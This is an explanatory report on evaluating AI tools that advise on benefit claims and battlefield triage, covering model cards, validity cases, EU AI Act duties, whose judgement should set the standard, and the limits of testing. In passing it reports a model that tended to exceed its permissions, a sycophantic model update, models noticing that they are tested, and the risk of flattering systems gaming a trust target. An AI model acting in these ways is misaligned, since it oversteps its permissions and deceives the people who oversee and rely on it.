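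| Results | The tool advised excusing 51 of the 60 claimants whom most officials excused (85%; 95% interval 74% to 92%) and refusing 513 of the 540 whom most officials refused (95%; 93% to 97%) |
| Known failures | It advised refusing five of the 12 claimants whom officials excused because of a lost notice |
| Confidence | The advice matched the majority on 98% of the 450 files with stated confidence of at least 90%, and on 82% of the rest. Four of the nine claimants it wrongly advised refusing were in the high-confidence group |
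| Not tested | Phone applications, other languages, and whether officials decide better with the tool |
| Excluded uses | Refusing a claim without an official's decision; judging whether a claimant is honest |

The agency with the farm workers can see that the tool is weakest on lost notices, the excuse its claimants probably need most. It could send those claims straight to officials, or test the tool on a few hundred of its own files. The agency that takes applications by phone learns that nobody has tested the tool on claims like its own. An agency that planned to recheck only low-confidence advice learns that this would have missed four of the nine wrongful refusals.

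### From model cards to system cards

In 2019, Mitchell and colleagues proposed the *model card* as a standard form for such disclosures. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) describes model cards as short documents that set out how a model performs and which value judgements went into its design and evaluation. The sample above is essentially a model card for one tool.

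AI companies now publish longer documents, often called *system cards*, with their general-purpose models. Some run to more than 100 pages, and they usually cover the safeguards around a model as well as the model itself. A system card can report how often a model misuses its tools or appears to notice that it is being tested, and a benefits agency would want to know both. But it can't describe which late claims the model will assess, or what role it will play in deciding them, if the company that made the model doesn't know that any agency will use it that way. Whoever turns the model into a benefits tool has to test that tool on benefits files and write the narrower disclosure, which may be more useful to the agency than the system card even if it is only two pages long.

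### A validity case for each claim

An agency could read the sample disclosure and still use the tool to refuse claims automatically. Mukundan and colleagues want the evidence to limit what an institution may do. In October 2026 they published a proposal for a *validity case*, a reasoned account of the evidence for each assertion a decision relies on.

They illustrate it with an employer whose model predicts which applicants would stay for a year. The model worked well on people hired in the past. Managers treat a low score as a sign of poor diligence, and the employer wants to reject low scorers automatically. The plan rests on three claims: that the applicant is likely to leave, that she lacks diligence, and that rejecting people like her improves recruitment. The employer has evidence only for the first, and only about people it hired. An assessor would make the employer drop the claim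 about diligence, including from the reasons it gives to applicants. The employer could not reject applicants automatically until it had evidence that the forecasts work for all applicants and that doing so improves recruitment.

Officials could make the same mistake with late claims. If the tool gives a claimant only a 10% chance of being excused, an official may conclude that she is lying. More records of the same kind would not show whether this is true. Mukundan and colleagues write $o$ for everything observed and $z$ for something hidden, which here could be honesty. Any account $q$ of how the two are related gives

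$$p_q(o,z) = p(o)\,q(z \mid o),$$

and adding up over all values of $z$ always returns the same $p(o)$. On one account, 80 of 100 low-scoring claimants are lying. On another, ten are lying and the rest are ill but have no paperwork. Both fit the agency's records exactly. To choose between them, it would need other evidence, such as asking hospitals about a sample of claimants.

A validity case answers seven questions. For late claims, the answers might begin like this:

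1. **What claim will support the decision?** Most officials would refuse this application. (The claim is not that the applicant is dishonest.)
2. **Do the observations support that meaning?** The verdicts came from three officials working blind, but people who gave up before applying are missing from the files.
3. **What could undermine the inference?** Hospital records sometimes reach the file too late for the tool to use them.
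4. **Why does the evidence apply here?** The agency compares its claimants and procedures with those in the test.
5. **What reliance is justified?** Officials may consider the advice, but the tool may not refuse anyone.
6. **Who must answer a challenge?** The agency names the people responsible and a reviewer with the power to correct a decision.
7. **When must reliance change?** A new model, a new rule or a rise in successful appeals requires a fresh look.

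The developer supplies evidence about the tool's abilities and limits, and the agency must show that this evidence applies to its own work. An assessor then makes one of four findings. If a claim has no clear meaning, the agency must reword or withdraw it. If the claim is clear but the evidence is insufficient, the agency must gather more evidence, narrow the use or stop relying on the claim. If the evidence supports a limited use, the agency may use the tool only for that purpose. If the evidence contradicts the claim, the agency must suspend the affected use and reconsider past decisions.

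The last finding makes the proposal stronger than a model card, which has no consequences of its own. Mukundan and colleagues also want limits on use to appear in the software and in staff procedures, because limits stated only in technical documents may have little effect. But there is no universal pass mark, so the assessor has to decide how much evidence to require for a given harm. Mukundan and colleagues accept that the proposal still needs testing, including tests of whether different assessors would reach consistent findings.

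### Reporting verification coverage

Konrad and colleagues propose a shorter report, *verification coverage*, to appear beside test scores in model cards. It describes the arrangements around one particular use of a model and has six components, each scored 1 if it is present and sufficiently documented and 0 if not. An invented agency might report the following:

| Component | What it covers | The agency's report | Score |
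|---|---|---|---|
| Domain coverage | Share of real use inside the declared scope | 96% of late claims | 1 |
| Verifier strength | Whether someone can check the outputs | Officials recheck a sample blind | 1 |
| Monitoring maturity | Whether someone would detect a decline after release | Monthly comparison with officials' verdicts | 1 |
| Accountability clarity | Whether a named party is responsible | The head of claims | 1 |
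| Contestability | Whether affected people can get reasons and appeal | Written reasons; appeals take 30 days | 1 |
| Revocation readiness | Whether written rules exist for withdrawing the tool | None | 0 |

The agency's average is 0.83, but the overall score is the lowest of the six:

$$\mathrm{VC}_{\min} = \min(1,1,1,1,1,0) = 0.$$

Under this rule, the agency may not use the tool until it has written rules for withdrawing it, even if the tool has a high test score. If all six components are present, the responsible institution may consider approving the tool but doesn't have to.

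Domain coverage is easy to misread because it measures the share of claims within the declared scope, which may be much larger than the share that the test cases represent. If the scope is "all late claims", domain coverage is 100% even if the developer tested only cases involving illness.

A regulator who applied the rule strictly would probably have to stop many tools already in use. Konrad and colleagues rate existing regulation in five fields as high, medium or low on each component, and every field has at least one low rating. In medicine, the low rating is for monitoring. They cite a review that found a prospective study of performance after release for only 62 of 692 AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (9.0%). In employment, the low rating is for revocation, because New York City requires a bias audit of hiring tools but sets no condition for withdrawing a tool.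 The ratings are illustrative and describe the regulation, so an individual tool could do better.

Scoring each component 0 or 1 also requires someone to make the difficult judgement of what counts as "sufficiently documented". An appeal that takes two weeks and one that takes two years might both score 1. Konrad and colleagues suggest also reporting response times and outcomes for appeals, and a claimant would learn more from those than from the score.

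### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act will require some of this disclosure, but most of the relevant duties do not apply yet. A law amending the Act, which took effect on 27 July 2026 according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 13*, the disclosure duty now starts on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. The recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) mention delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national oversight. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act* notes that the high-risk uses include essential services, so a tool that helps decide who gets public benefits would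 normally count as high-risk.

Article 13 requires the provider, the Act's term for the developer, to supply instructions for use. According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, these must include the intended purpose, the accuracy found in testing, the metrics used to measure it, known circumstances that could affect that accuracy, and the arrangements for human oversight. When appropriate, they must also cover performance for particular groups and information about the test data.

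This would cover much of the sample disclosure. But for context-dependent decisions, "accuracy" usually means agreement with people, and Article 13 does not expressly require the developer to describe those people, report how well they agreed with each other, or give confidence intervals. A regulator might still demand all of these, since the instructions must be "concise, complete, correct and clear", but the instructions go to the agency rather than the claimant.

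The AI Act's definition of intended purpose, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes uses described in sales materials as well as in the instructions. A developer would therefore find it hard to use the manual to exclude automatic refusals from the intended purpose while advertising them in a brochure.

Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* explains that Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to take steps to follow the provider's instructions, make sure that any input data they control is relevant and representative, and keep logs. Under Article 25, according to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.25*, a deployer that changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk takes on the provider's role, and the original provider must help it with information and technical access.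 An agency that used a general office chatbot to decide late claims could therefore have to write the instructions itself.

CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that the company that makes a general-purpose model and a company that builds a tool with it can each have their own duties. Article 53 requires the model's maker to document its capabilities and limits for companies that build on it. Annex XII sets the minimum contents, which include the tasks the model is meant for, the acceptable-use policy, the formats of inputs and outputs, and information about training and testing data. The annex has no separate item for test results. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the 2026 amendments did not postpone them.

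The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses the term *context of use* for a model's specific role and scope in answering a stated question. Under its 2025 draft guidance on AI in drug development, the evidence needed depends on how much the model influences a decision and how much harm a wrong decision would do. By this standard, a tool that refused late claims on its own would need much stronger evidence than one that only suggested which claims to excuse. Konrad and colleagues report that, for software that advises clinicians, the FDA also considers whether the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation. An official could do that with the whole file but not with only a score.

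### Who has to do the testing

Critics can object that disclosure shifts responsibility from the developer, which can test the model, to people who can't. A small agency may have nobody who understands a confidence interval. A claimant has no test files and may not know that the agency uses the tool. If the tool wrongly advises the agency to refuse her claim because her notice was lost, the developer can reply that it disclosed this weakness and the agency bought the tool anyway.

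Huang and Grote agree that ordinary people can't be expected to assess a model's reliability. In their view, experts must produce the evidence through documentation, validation, audits and monitoring, and the public is entitled to assurance that the evidence exists and is good enough. The claimant's role is to contest the decision about her, but even this can be difficult. An agency might tell her that it would have excused her if her hospital stay had been longer, but Huang and Grote warn that such explanations are an inefficient way to find errors in data. They suggest letting people test a limited number of altered cases on the model, so the claimant could check what would happen if the log showed that her notice went to an old address.

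Supporters of disclosure can reply that outside experts should check the developer's claims. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) borrow accounting's distinction between *audits* and *assurance*. An audit checks results, usually after release, while assurance also examines how people produced them and can start before the system exists. Outside assessors interview everyone from managers to users, collect data, code and documents, and rate each stage of the work. In their final report, they give the whole system one of four grades. The lowest is for inadequate access, so a company can't avoid a poor grade by hiding its test files.

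Kim and colleagues tried the method on two systems, including one that a public agency was testing to allocate housing aid. They interviewed seven people there. One user of the system had no way to find out what effect the model had on the people it was meant to help. Three successive teams had worked on the model, and staff turnover had left gaps in what people knew about it. A model card would probably omit both of these useful findings. But the researchers did not collect test data or performance figures in either trial, and they interviewed nobody who needed housing. The trials suggest that outsiders can find organisational problems, but they provide no evidence that outsiders can confirm a figure such as 85%.

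Companies also have little reason to volunteer for outside assurance. One of the six experts whom Kim and colleagues consulted could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to it. (PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance services, sponsors the university centre that helped to fund the research.) Thirty agencies could change this by refusing to buy a tool without an outside report, and they could share the cost of the report. Each would still have to check that the report applied to its own claimants.

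If developers had to pay for harm caused by false claims in their disclosures, or by known failures they left out, they would have a reason to test thoroughly before publishing. They can also usually test more cheaply than their customers. But liability works less well for small losses. A claimant who lost one month's payment is unlikely to sue, and she would have to prove that the tool's advice caused the refusal, even though an official made the decision. Liability for false disclosures also does not cover harm from a bad tool that the developer described honestly.

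For that case, the developer or the agency needs a duty to withhold the tool. Mukundan and colleagues put the burden of proof on the institution that relies on an assertion, so a claimant does not have to disprove it. Konrad and colleagues would block any use that lacks a required component. OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which tended to exceed its permissions, instead of releasing it with a warning. A developer can also withhold only part of a tool. The developer in the sample could program the tool to give no advice whenever a file suggests a lost notice, and to send those claims straight to an official. This would protect claimants even if nobody at the agency had read the disclosure.

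## Whose judgement is the standard when people disagree

All four views rely on human verdicts at some point. When officials disagree, the developer has to choose whose verdict to use as the standard, and a model that passes the check under one choice may fail it under another.

Suppose ten officials read the file of the claimant who applied three weeks late because she was in hospital. Seven excuse the delay and three refuse. One of the three misread a date and thought she went home after two days. Another had a copy of the file without the hospital's letter. The third has every fact right but thinks a patient who can use a phone should have called during those three weeks.

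Only this third official disagrees with the seven about values, specifically about how much to expect of someone who is ill. One of the other two misread the date. The other did not have the letter, and her refusal may have been sensible given what she saw. A developer that records a split of seven to three makes the claim look more contested than it is, because if all ten officials had the letter and read the date correctly, nine would probably excuse the claimant.

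The developer can check this by giving the officials the complete file with a verified list of dates and asking them to decide again, without telling them how their colleagues voted. Most disagreement caused by errors or missing documents should then disappear. The developer should also repeat some files unannounced a few weeks later to see how often officials contradict themselves. Any remaining disagreement probably comes from different values or a vague rule. Much may remain, as it did among the Swiss psychiatrists who assessed one claimant from identical information.

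### Five possible standards

Suppose that on another file, six officials still excuse the claimant after the second round and four still refuse. The table shows what a model would have to do to pass under each of five human standards.

| Human standard | What counts as a pass on this file |
|---|---|
| The majority | The model excuses the claimant |
| Experts | It gives the verdict of people chosen for their knowledge, such as senior appeal judges, even if most officials disagree |
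| Affected groups | It gives the verdict that claimants, or people who have been in her position, think is right |
| The full spread of opinion | It excuses her in about 60% of runs, or reports that officials split six to four |
| One accountable person | It gives the verdict of the named official who answers for the decision |

The majority's judgement is the easiest standard to use, and it reduces the effect of individual mistakes. But if six people out of ten would agree to a request and four would refuse, this standard gives the four no weight, even if they have noticed something that the six missed.

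Experts are a better standard for some parts of the decision than for others. A doctor knows whether a patient with a broken hip could have made a phone call, and an appeal judge knows what the courts have ruled. Neither kind of knowledge is enough to decide how much an agency should ask of a frightened hospital patient. Expertise in ethics may not help much either, judging by the philosophers in Kilov and colleagues' experiment.

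Claimants know things that officials may not, such as how long the agency keeps callers on hold, but they also have an interest in a lenient rule. Officials have interests too, since a strict rule may mean fewer files to process.

Matching the full spread of human judgements makes sense for a model that describes opinion, but it is a bad standard for one that decides claims. If a model excuses this claimant in 60% of runs, two people with identical files could get opposite results by chance. The agency can make better use of the spread by sending contested files to a person.

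If one accountable person's judgement is the standard, claimants know whom to challenge, and a court or minister can overrule that person. But the developer might pick someone whose verdicts the model already matches, so the agency should name the person before the test.

An agency can use different standards for different parts of the decision. It could ask doctors whether the claimant was able to phone, let an accountable official decide how much to expect of sick people, and ask former claimants whether the model is missing something about their lives.

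### Describing a case and judging it

After choosing its judges, the developer has to decide what to ask them. It can ask whether someone broke the rule, or it can ask only about facts, such as whether the claimant was seriously ill, and have software apply the rule. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that the two methods produce different verdicts.

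The researchers invented four simple rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in flats and guidelines for online comments. Each rule banned three features. A school meal, for example, broke the policy if it was high in sugar, included a significant amount of fried food or had less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables. For each rule, the researchers collected 2,000 images or comments and showed each item to two groups of 20 people. One group never saw the rule and only reported which of the three features were present. If a person reported any of them, the researchers counted that as a judgement that the item broke the rule. The other group read the rule, decided whether the item broke it, and then ticked the features that justified their decision.

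The procedure in which people only described features identified more violations under all four rules, even though both procedures apply the same rules and should give the same results. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The two groups differed significantly on 3.5% of the comments and 37.8% of the meals, rising to 63% for meals whose features people found hard to agree on.

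Part of the gap could come from how violations are counted. A person who describes three features has three chances to report one by mistake, and a 5% chance of error on each gives about a 14% chance of a false violation. But people who judged the rule also reported 11 of the 12 features less often, which the counting can't explain. Perhaps someone who has just approved a meal doesn't like to tick "high sugar". The researchers tested something close to this by asking for the features before the verdict, and the verdicts did not change significantly. Telling the describers about the setting, for instance that the clothes were for an office or school, did not remove the gap either.

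Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give others the benefit of the doubt when a mistake could harm someone. This is plausible, but the rules in their study were fictional and the judges were online workers in the US and Canada. Officials with a backlog of cases may be less generous.

The researchers then trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels and tested them on new items against the verdicts of people who had judged whether the items broke the rule. The classifiers trained on descriptions were less accurate and more likely to predict a violation where people saw none. Training on descriptions reduced accuracy about as much as corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data. For comments, switching to a larger classifier raised accuracy by 2.1%, while training the smaller one on people's judgements raised it by 5.5%. Results for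 comments varied a lot between runs.

A current language model can read the rule directly, so the training result may not apply to it. But a developer that asks people to describe files and then computes the verdicts from their descriptions is still comparing the model with a standard that no official applied. Balagopalan and colleagues recommend at least testing on judgements that people made about the rule itself, in the setting where the model will work.

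It is hard to predict which way the error would go for late claims. In the experiment, every feature counted against someone, but a serious illness counts in a claimant's favour. People who only describe files might call more illnesses serious, while people who decide claims might give claimants the benefit of the doubt, and either tendency would lead to more excusals. The developer can avoid the problem by asking officials whether they would excuse this claimant, since that is the question they actually face.

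### Testing group by group

Balagopalan and colleagues also expect such judgements to vary between groups, cultures, places and times. An agreement test that pools everyone's judgements into one score can hide a model's failure to match a particular group.

Suppose 80 of a developer's 100 judges live in cities and 20 live in remote districts where the post is often a week late. The model agrees with 90% of the city judges' verdicts and 60% of the others'. Its overall agreement is

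$$0.8 \times 0.90 + 0.2 \times 0.60 = 0.84,$$

which looks respectable. Only the separate figures show that the model may be too strict about late letters.

The developer also has to measure how often the people in each group agree with one another. If the rural judges agree with each other only 62% of the time, the model's 60% agreement with them is about as good as another rural judge's would be. If they agree with each other 90% of the time, they probably know something about the post that the model's judgement doesn't reflect.

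Comparing results across groups of claimants is a separate check, because a model can match every group of judges on average and still differ from them mainly on files from one group of claimants. Balagopalan and colleagues ran a similar check on online comments. The classifier trained on descriptions reported more violations than the one trained on judgements, by 13.5% for comments that mentioned men and 14.6% for comments that mentioned women. They call the analysis preliminary, and the difference of about one point is too small to support a conclusion.

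With more groups, each figure is based on fewer cases. A developer that tests 20 groups will probably find one that looks bad by chance, and if it has only 15 judges from a district, it may miss a real problem there. It should therefore choose the groups in advance, starting with those whose circumstances are relevant to the rule, such as carers, people without a fixed address and people who need an interpreter. It should also collect extra verdicts from each group.

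### When people are evenly split

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) used the full spread of opinion as its standard. The researchers collected personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, along with other users' verdicts and reasons. Because the forum was probably in the models' training data, they had GPT-4o mini rewrite each story and kept only the 7.2% that GPT-4o mini never recognised as coming from the forum. That left 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 human judgements, about 32 per dilemma.

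Each model judged each dilemma as many times as people had. The gap was the difference between how often people and the model called the behaviour acceptable. If 60% of people and 90% of the model's answers did so, the gap was 0.30. OpenAI's models had an average gap of about 0.25. A panel that mixed answers from several companies' models had the smallest gap, 0.22.

The models matched people well when at least nine in ten people agreed. On the most evenly split dilemmas, the gap grew to about 0.34 for the OpenAI models and 0.30 for the panel, and even the best models often settled on one verdict, usually "acceptable".

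This pattern is partly arithmetic. A judge who always gives the same verdict will be off by 0.5 on a dilemma that splits people evenly, but by only 0.05 where 95% of people share that verdict. If the researchers had asked one thoughtful person the same question 32 times, she would have shown a larger gap on the split dilemmas than the models did. The result therefore shows that one model is a poor substitute for a crowd, but it is no evidence that the models judged hard cases badly. The difference between a model and a crowd matters because people who all consult the same model will mostly hear one opinion, while someone who asks five friends may hear two.

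The models' reasons were also less varied than people's. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people's ten most common. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. Here too, some narrowing was inevitable because the comparison is between a few models and a very large number of people.

Russo and colleagues reduced the gap by giving the model, before each answer, a few values that people often cite in that kind of dilemma, drawn at random in proportion to how often people cite them. The average gap fell from 22 percentage points to 8, and from 31 to 5 on the dilemmas with the least agreement. The values came from the dataset used for the test, so the gain on new dilemmas might be smaller. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and Reddit users are not a cross-section of the public.

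A user normally asks once, and a single answer can convey the range of human judgements only by describing it. Russo and colleagues suggest combining several moral perspectives in one reply. A benefits tool could do the same by telling the official that colleagues tend to disagree on files like this one, and why.

### In the Moment

*In the Moment*, a programme funded by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), tries to match a model to one particular person and then checks whether that person would hand decisions over to it. The programme began with battlefield triage, where a medic who can't treat everyone at once must decide which of the wounded to treat first.

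DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) explains that the usual tests need people to agree on the right outcome, but trusted experts disagree in the situations the programme studies. The programme was inspired by medical imaging, where radiologists often draw the edge of an organ in slightly different places. Researchers there check whether an algorithm's outline falls within the range of the experts' outlines, and they call the algorithm comparable to a human if it does so over many trials.

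Triage decisions don't have a range in this sense. An outline halfway between two experts' outlines is a fair compromise, but when two medics disagree about which soldier to treat first, there is no halfway choice. This may be why the programme compares people and models on *attributes*, measurable tendencies in how someone decides.

*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version. It has 62 triage scenarios and six attributes, including following protocol, avoiding risk, fairness and *moral desert*, which here means giving priority to patients who behaved better. Each option in a scenario expresses a high or low level of an attribute. For example, a medic who treats someone from her own group ahead of a stranger shows low fairness. The scenario's author assigned these labels, and at least one other researcher reviewed them.

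To make a model decide like a very fair person, the researchers define fairness in its system prompt and describe how such a person decides. They run the model five times with this prompt and five times with one for low fairness. An option gains a point each time the model picks it under the high-fairness prompt and loses a point each time the model picks it under the low-fairness prompt. Suppose the model picks option A four times and option B once under the high-fairness prompt, then A once and B four times under the low-fairness prompt. A scores 4 − 1 = 3, B scores 1 − 4 = −3, and the system picks A.

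The best model was Llama 2 13B, from 2023. Without instructions, it picked the option that matched the target about half the time. With Hu and colleagues' full method, it did so 83.0% of the time for high targets and 86.4% for low ones, averaged over the attributes. The method was therefore about as accurate at the less admirable end of a scale as at the admirable end.

Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026), an account by one of the programme's contractors, describes a later design that learns an individual's style from a few examples. A language model scores each option on each attribute, and a separate statistical step turns the scores into a recommendation. A user can therefore see which attribute led to a recommendation, although the scores still come from a language model.

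The programme measures success by trust, which *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) defines as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to the system. Turek, who managed the programme at the time, contrasts this with the usual focus on technical measures such as error rates.

### What the military medics preferred

The main results come from slides by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*. The team recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and an Army division in Hawaii, most of them combat medics, and reports results for 64. By this stage the programme was measuring four attributes:

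- *merit focus*, or how far a person's priorities depend on whether patients were to blame for what happened;
- *affiliation focus*, or how far they favour patients from their own military unit;
- *personal safety*, or how far they put their own safety first when there is danger;
- *search or stay*, or whether they look for more casualties or keep treating the ones they have.

Each participant made a series of triage decisions, which the researchers used to build a profile of that person. The researchers then chose the AI settings closest to the profile for an aligned system and those furthest from it for a misaligned one. The participant saw decisions by both systems and by a baseline with no such setting, and rated how much they trusted each.

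Participants trusted a system more when its decisions were closer to their own, but the relationship was weak. The correlation was 0.22 when the systems varied on one attribute and 0.23 when they varied on several. This similarity therefore accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in trust (the square of the correlation). Other factors, which might include how trusting a person is in general, accounted for the rest.

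When participants had to choose between the aligned system and the baseline, they chose the aligned one 85% of the time. This is compatible with the correlation of 0.22, which sounds much weaker, because a forced choice records which system someone prefers but not by how much. If every medic rated the aligned system 3.6 out of 5 and the baseline 3.5, all of them would choose the aligned one. The slides also attribute the 85% to "delegators" without defining the term, so the figure may leave out people who preferred to delegate to neither.

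The original plan included a human triage professional as a control, but the slides give no results for one. The slides therefore show that medics prefer a system set to decide as they do over one that isn't, but not whether they would prefer it to a colleague.

The slides contain better evidence that the attributes are real. The researchers put people in a virtual-reality emergency where they could move freely and treat patients in any order. The profiles predicted whom people treated first and whom they evacuated in this more realistic setting, so the test measures more than how people fill in forms.

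British researchers ran similar trials in October 2025 at barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton in Oxfordshire. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026 by Dstl, the UK's defence laboratory, explains that medics made decisions at a desktop and then in virtual reality. Afterwards, they reviewed decisions by a "medic" who was either aligned or misaligned with them, and decided whether they would delegate to that medic. The attributes included merit, affiliation, and a patient's expected length and quality of life. Dstl's account does not include results from the trials.

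The British participants learned only afterwards that the medic was an AI. This is a good way to study the effect of the decisions alone, since opinions about AI can't interfere. But a medic in the field would know she was handing a patient over to a machine, and might be more reluctant to do so, or might assume that a machine has fewer biases.

### Trust is not correctness

In these experiments, one medic may trust a system that another distrusts. Suppose one medic always treats her own unit first and another never considers which unit a patient belongs to. The researchers would set the first medic's aligned system to favour her unit, and the same system could be the second medic's misaligned one. If each medic trusts the system that decides as they do, their trust is evidence about the medics and can't show which system treats patients better.

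Other research distinguishes trust in AI from the quality of the work. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), participants who were more comfortable delegating to AI ended up much more confident in their output (a correlation of 0.68), but their output was no more valid or complete. *Not someone, but something* (2025), an essay on trust in medical AI, cites a clinical study in which professionals often followed incorrect AI recommendations, even in high-risk cases.

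People who trust a system don't necessarily want to hand a decision over to it. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), participants could delegate fully, check the AI's answer or reject its help. They delegated fully in 12.2% of 392 trials. Even when they rated the AI highly, they kept control 79.3% of the time. A forced choice between two systems doesn't let people keep control of the decision, as these participants usually did.

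Kitware reports that DARPA aims to raise the share of decisions that people delegate from 60% to 85% in the second phase, which has moved from triage to cybersecurity. This research goal is easy to measure, but it would be dangerous as a condition for release, because a developer could meet it with a persuasive or flattering system. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update also did well on a measure of whether people liked it.

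Some of the attributes may conflict with medical ethics. The International Committee of the Red Cross explains in its casebook on the law of war that only medical reasons justify treating one wounded person before another. A system whose judgements match those of a medic with a high affiliation focus could break this rule and still score well on alignment.

The conflict is more serious in some scenarios than in others. Dstl describes affiliation as a choice between patients with comparable injuries, where medical reasons don't settle who goes first. Favouring a comrade is then a questionable way to break a tie, but nobody with worse injuries has to wait. *ALIGN* (2025), which uses Hu and colleagues' scenarios, gives an example of a choice that is harder to defend. A thief and the person who tried to stop him are both hurt, and the thief's injuries are more serious. The baseline model treats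 the thief first, but the model set to high moral desert treats the other patient first because he has more "moral merit".

### The programme's reply

People who disagree about the best answer can still agree that some answers are wrong. Two medics may reasonably differ over whether to keep treating one patient or search for others, but both can reject leaving the worst injured until last because he is a thief. DARPA starts from the view that these decisions have no agreed right answer, so correctness can't be tested. That is a fair objection to an answer key, but a test could still check for answers that people agree are wrong.

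The programme's stated aim also goes beyond trust. DARPA's *When should machines decide?* (2024) describes the aim as AI that we are willing to trust "and not be foolish to do so". Turek told the medical magazine Proto (2022) that deciding which humans should serve as models is itself a research question, and that integrity and perceived benevolence are essential when people decide whom to trust. Choosing these people carefully would help, since a medic with integrity is less likely to abandon a badly injured prisoner. However, the published experiments matched systems to whoever took part, and a person can seem benevolent without being so.

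DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023) says that the programme has advisers on ethics and law throughout, and that Turek expects it to support systems that humans can choose to override. Sara Gerke, a law professor who spoke to Proto, says people are especially prone to follow an AI's advice in emergencies, and asks whether a medic who disagrees with the tool would have to obey it. Matching a system to its individual user weakens the override further, because a medic who favours her own unit is especially unlikely to notice that the system does the same.

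None of these replies directly addresses the conflict over medical ethics, but the programme's method could reduce it. Because the researchers can set each attribute separately, an army could fix affiliation focus at its lowest level for every user and match the AI to individual users only on choices that medical ethics leaves open, such as whether to search or stay. The army would have to accept that medics who would have favoured their own unit might trust the result less.

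A benefits agency has even less reason to match a system to each official. Each assistant would be as strict or lenient as its official, so a claimant's payment would depend on which official handled her claim, much as it does under the "benefits roulette". An agency that borrowed the method would do better to measure how strict its officials are, have an accountable person choose one setting within the law, and publish that choice so that claimants can challenge it.

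## Why no set of test cases covers every context

Even after an agency settles whose judgement is the standard, it can compare a model with that standard on only a limited number of files, and later claims will differ from those files in ways that may matter. Four limits are easy to confuse: there are too many combinations of facts to try, a sample can't rule out rare errors, rules don't settle every case in advance, and no general method can prove how every program will behave. More testing helps with only some of these limits.

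### Counting the combinations

Suppose twelve facts can affect whether an official excuses a late claim, such as the length of the delay, the claimant's illness and whether anyone could have phoned for her. If each fact has three possible values (a mild, serious or disabling illness, say), the number of different claims is

$$3^{12} = 531{,}441.$$

A test of 300 different combinations covers less than 0.06% of those possible. If three officials each spent ten minutes judging every combination, their combined time would be about 150 years of one official's work. A thirteenth fact would triple that time.

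The count overstates the problem in some ways, because many combinations never occur and others obviously deserve the same verdict. For example, if the claimant was in a coma for the whole three weeks, it makes no difference whether she had a phone. But the count understates the problem in other ways, because real delays have more than three lengths and nobody can be sure that the list of twelve facts is complete.

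We can also learn from a test about combinations it doesn't include. A model that excuses a claimant with a broken hip will probably excuse one who spent as long in hospital with pneumonia. *Coverage* is the share of situations arising in use that the tested cases represent, and one file can represent thousands of others if the model treats them all alike. But the developer doesn't know in advance which files the model treats alike. To draw any conclusion about an untested combination, the developer has to assume that some differences between files don't affect the model's judgement. When only 300 of 531,441 possible files are tested, nearly all conclusions about the model's judgements depend on that assumption.

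### What 300 clean cases can show

Random sampling reduces this dependence. If the developer draws the test files at random from the claims the model will decide, it can put an upper bound on the rate of disagreement without knowing which facts matter. As with the 20 claims from people in jail, the 95% bound is the rate $p$ at which the model would have only a 5% chance of getting through all $n$ files without a disagreement:

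$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

With 300 files and no disagreements, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as about 1%. An agency that decides 100,000 late claims a year could see 1,000 disagreements. To lower this upper bound to 1 in 100,000, the developer needs about 300,000 files, also with no disagreements. One disagreement among the original 300 raises the bound to 1.6%, and the developer would need about 470 files in total to get it back to 1%.

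The bound holds only if the files are a random sample of the claims in use, and it applies only to the average error rate over all claims. If one claim in a hundred involves an interpreter, a sample of 300 contains about three of them, and finding no errors in those three is compatible with an error rate of 63% on such claims.

Engineers met this problem long before language models. A critical part of a commercial aircraft should have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. By the same arithmetic, showing this through testing would take three billion flights without a failure, or more than three million years of flying for one aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical methods can't establish reliability at this level, even for software with built-in backups.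 Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly argues that only "relatively modest" levels of reliability can be justified scientifically. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. Test fleets at the time would have needed tens or even hundreds of years to drive that far.

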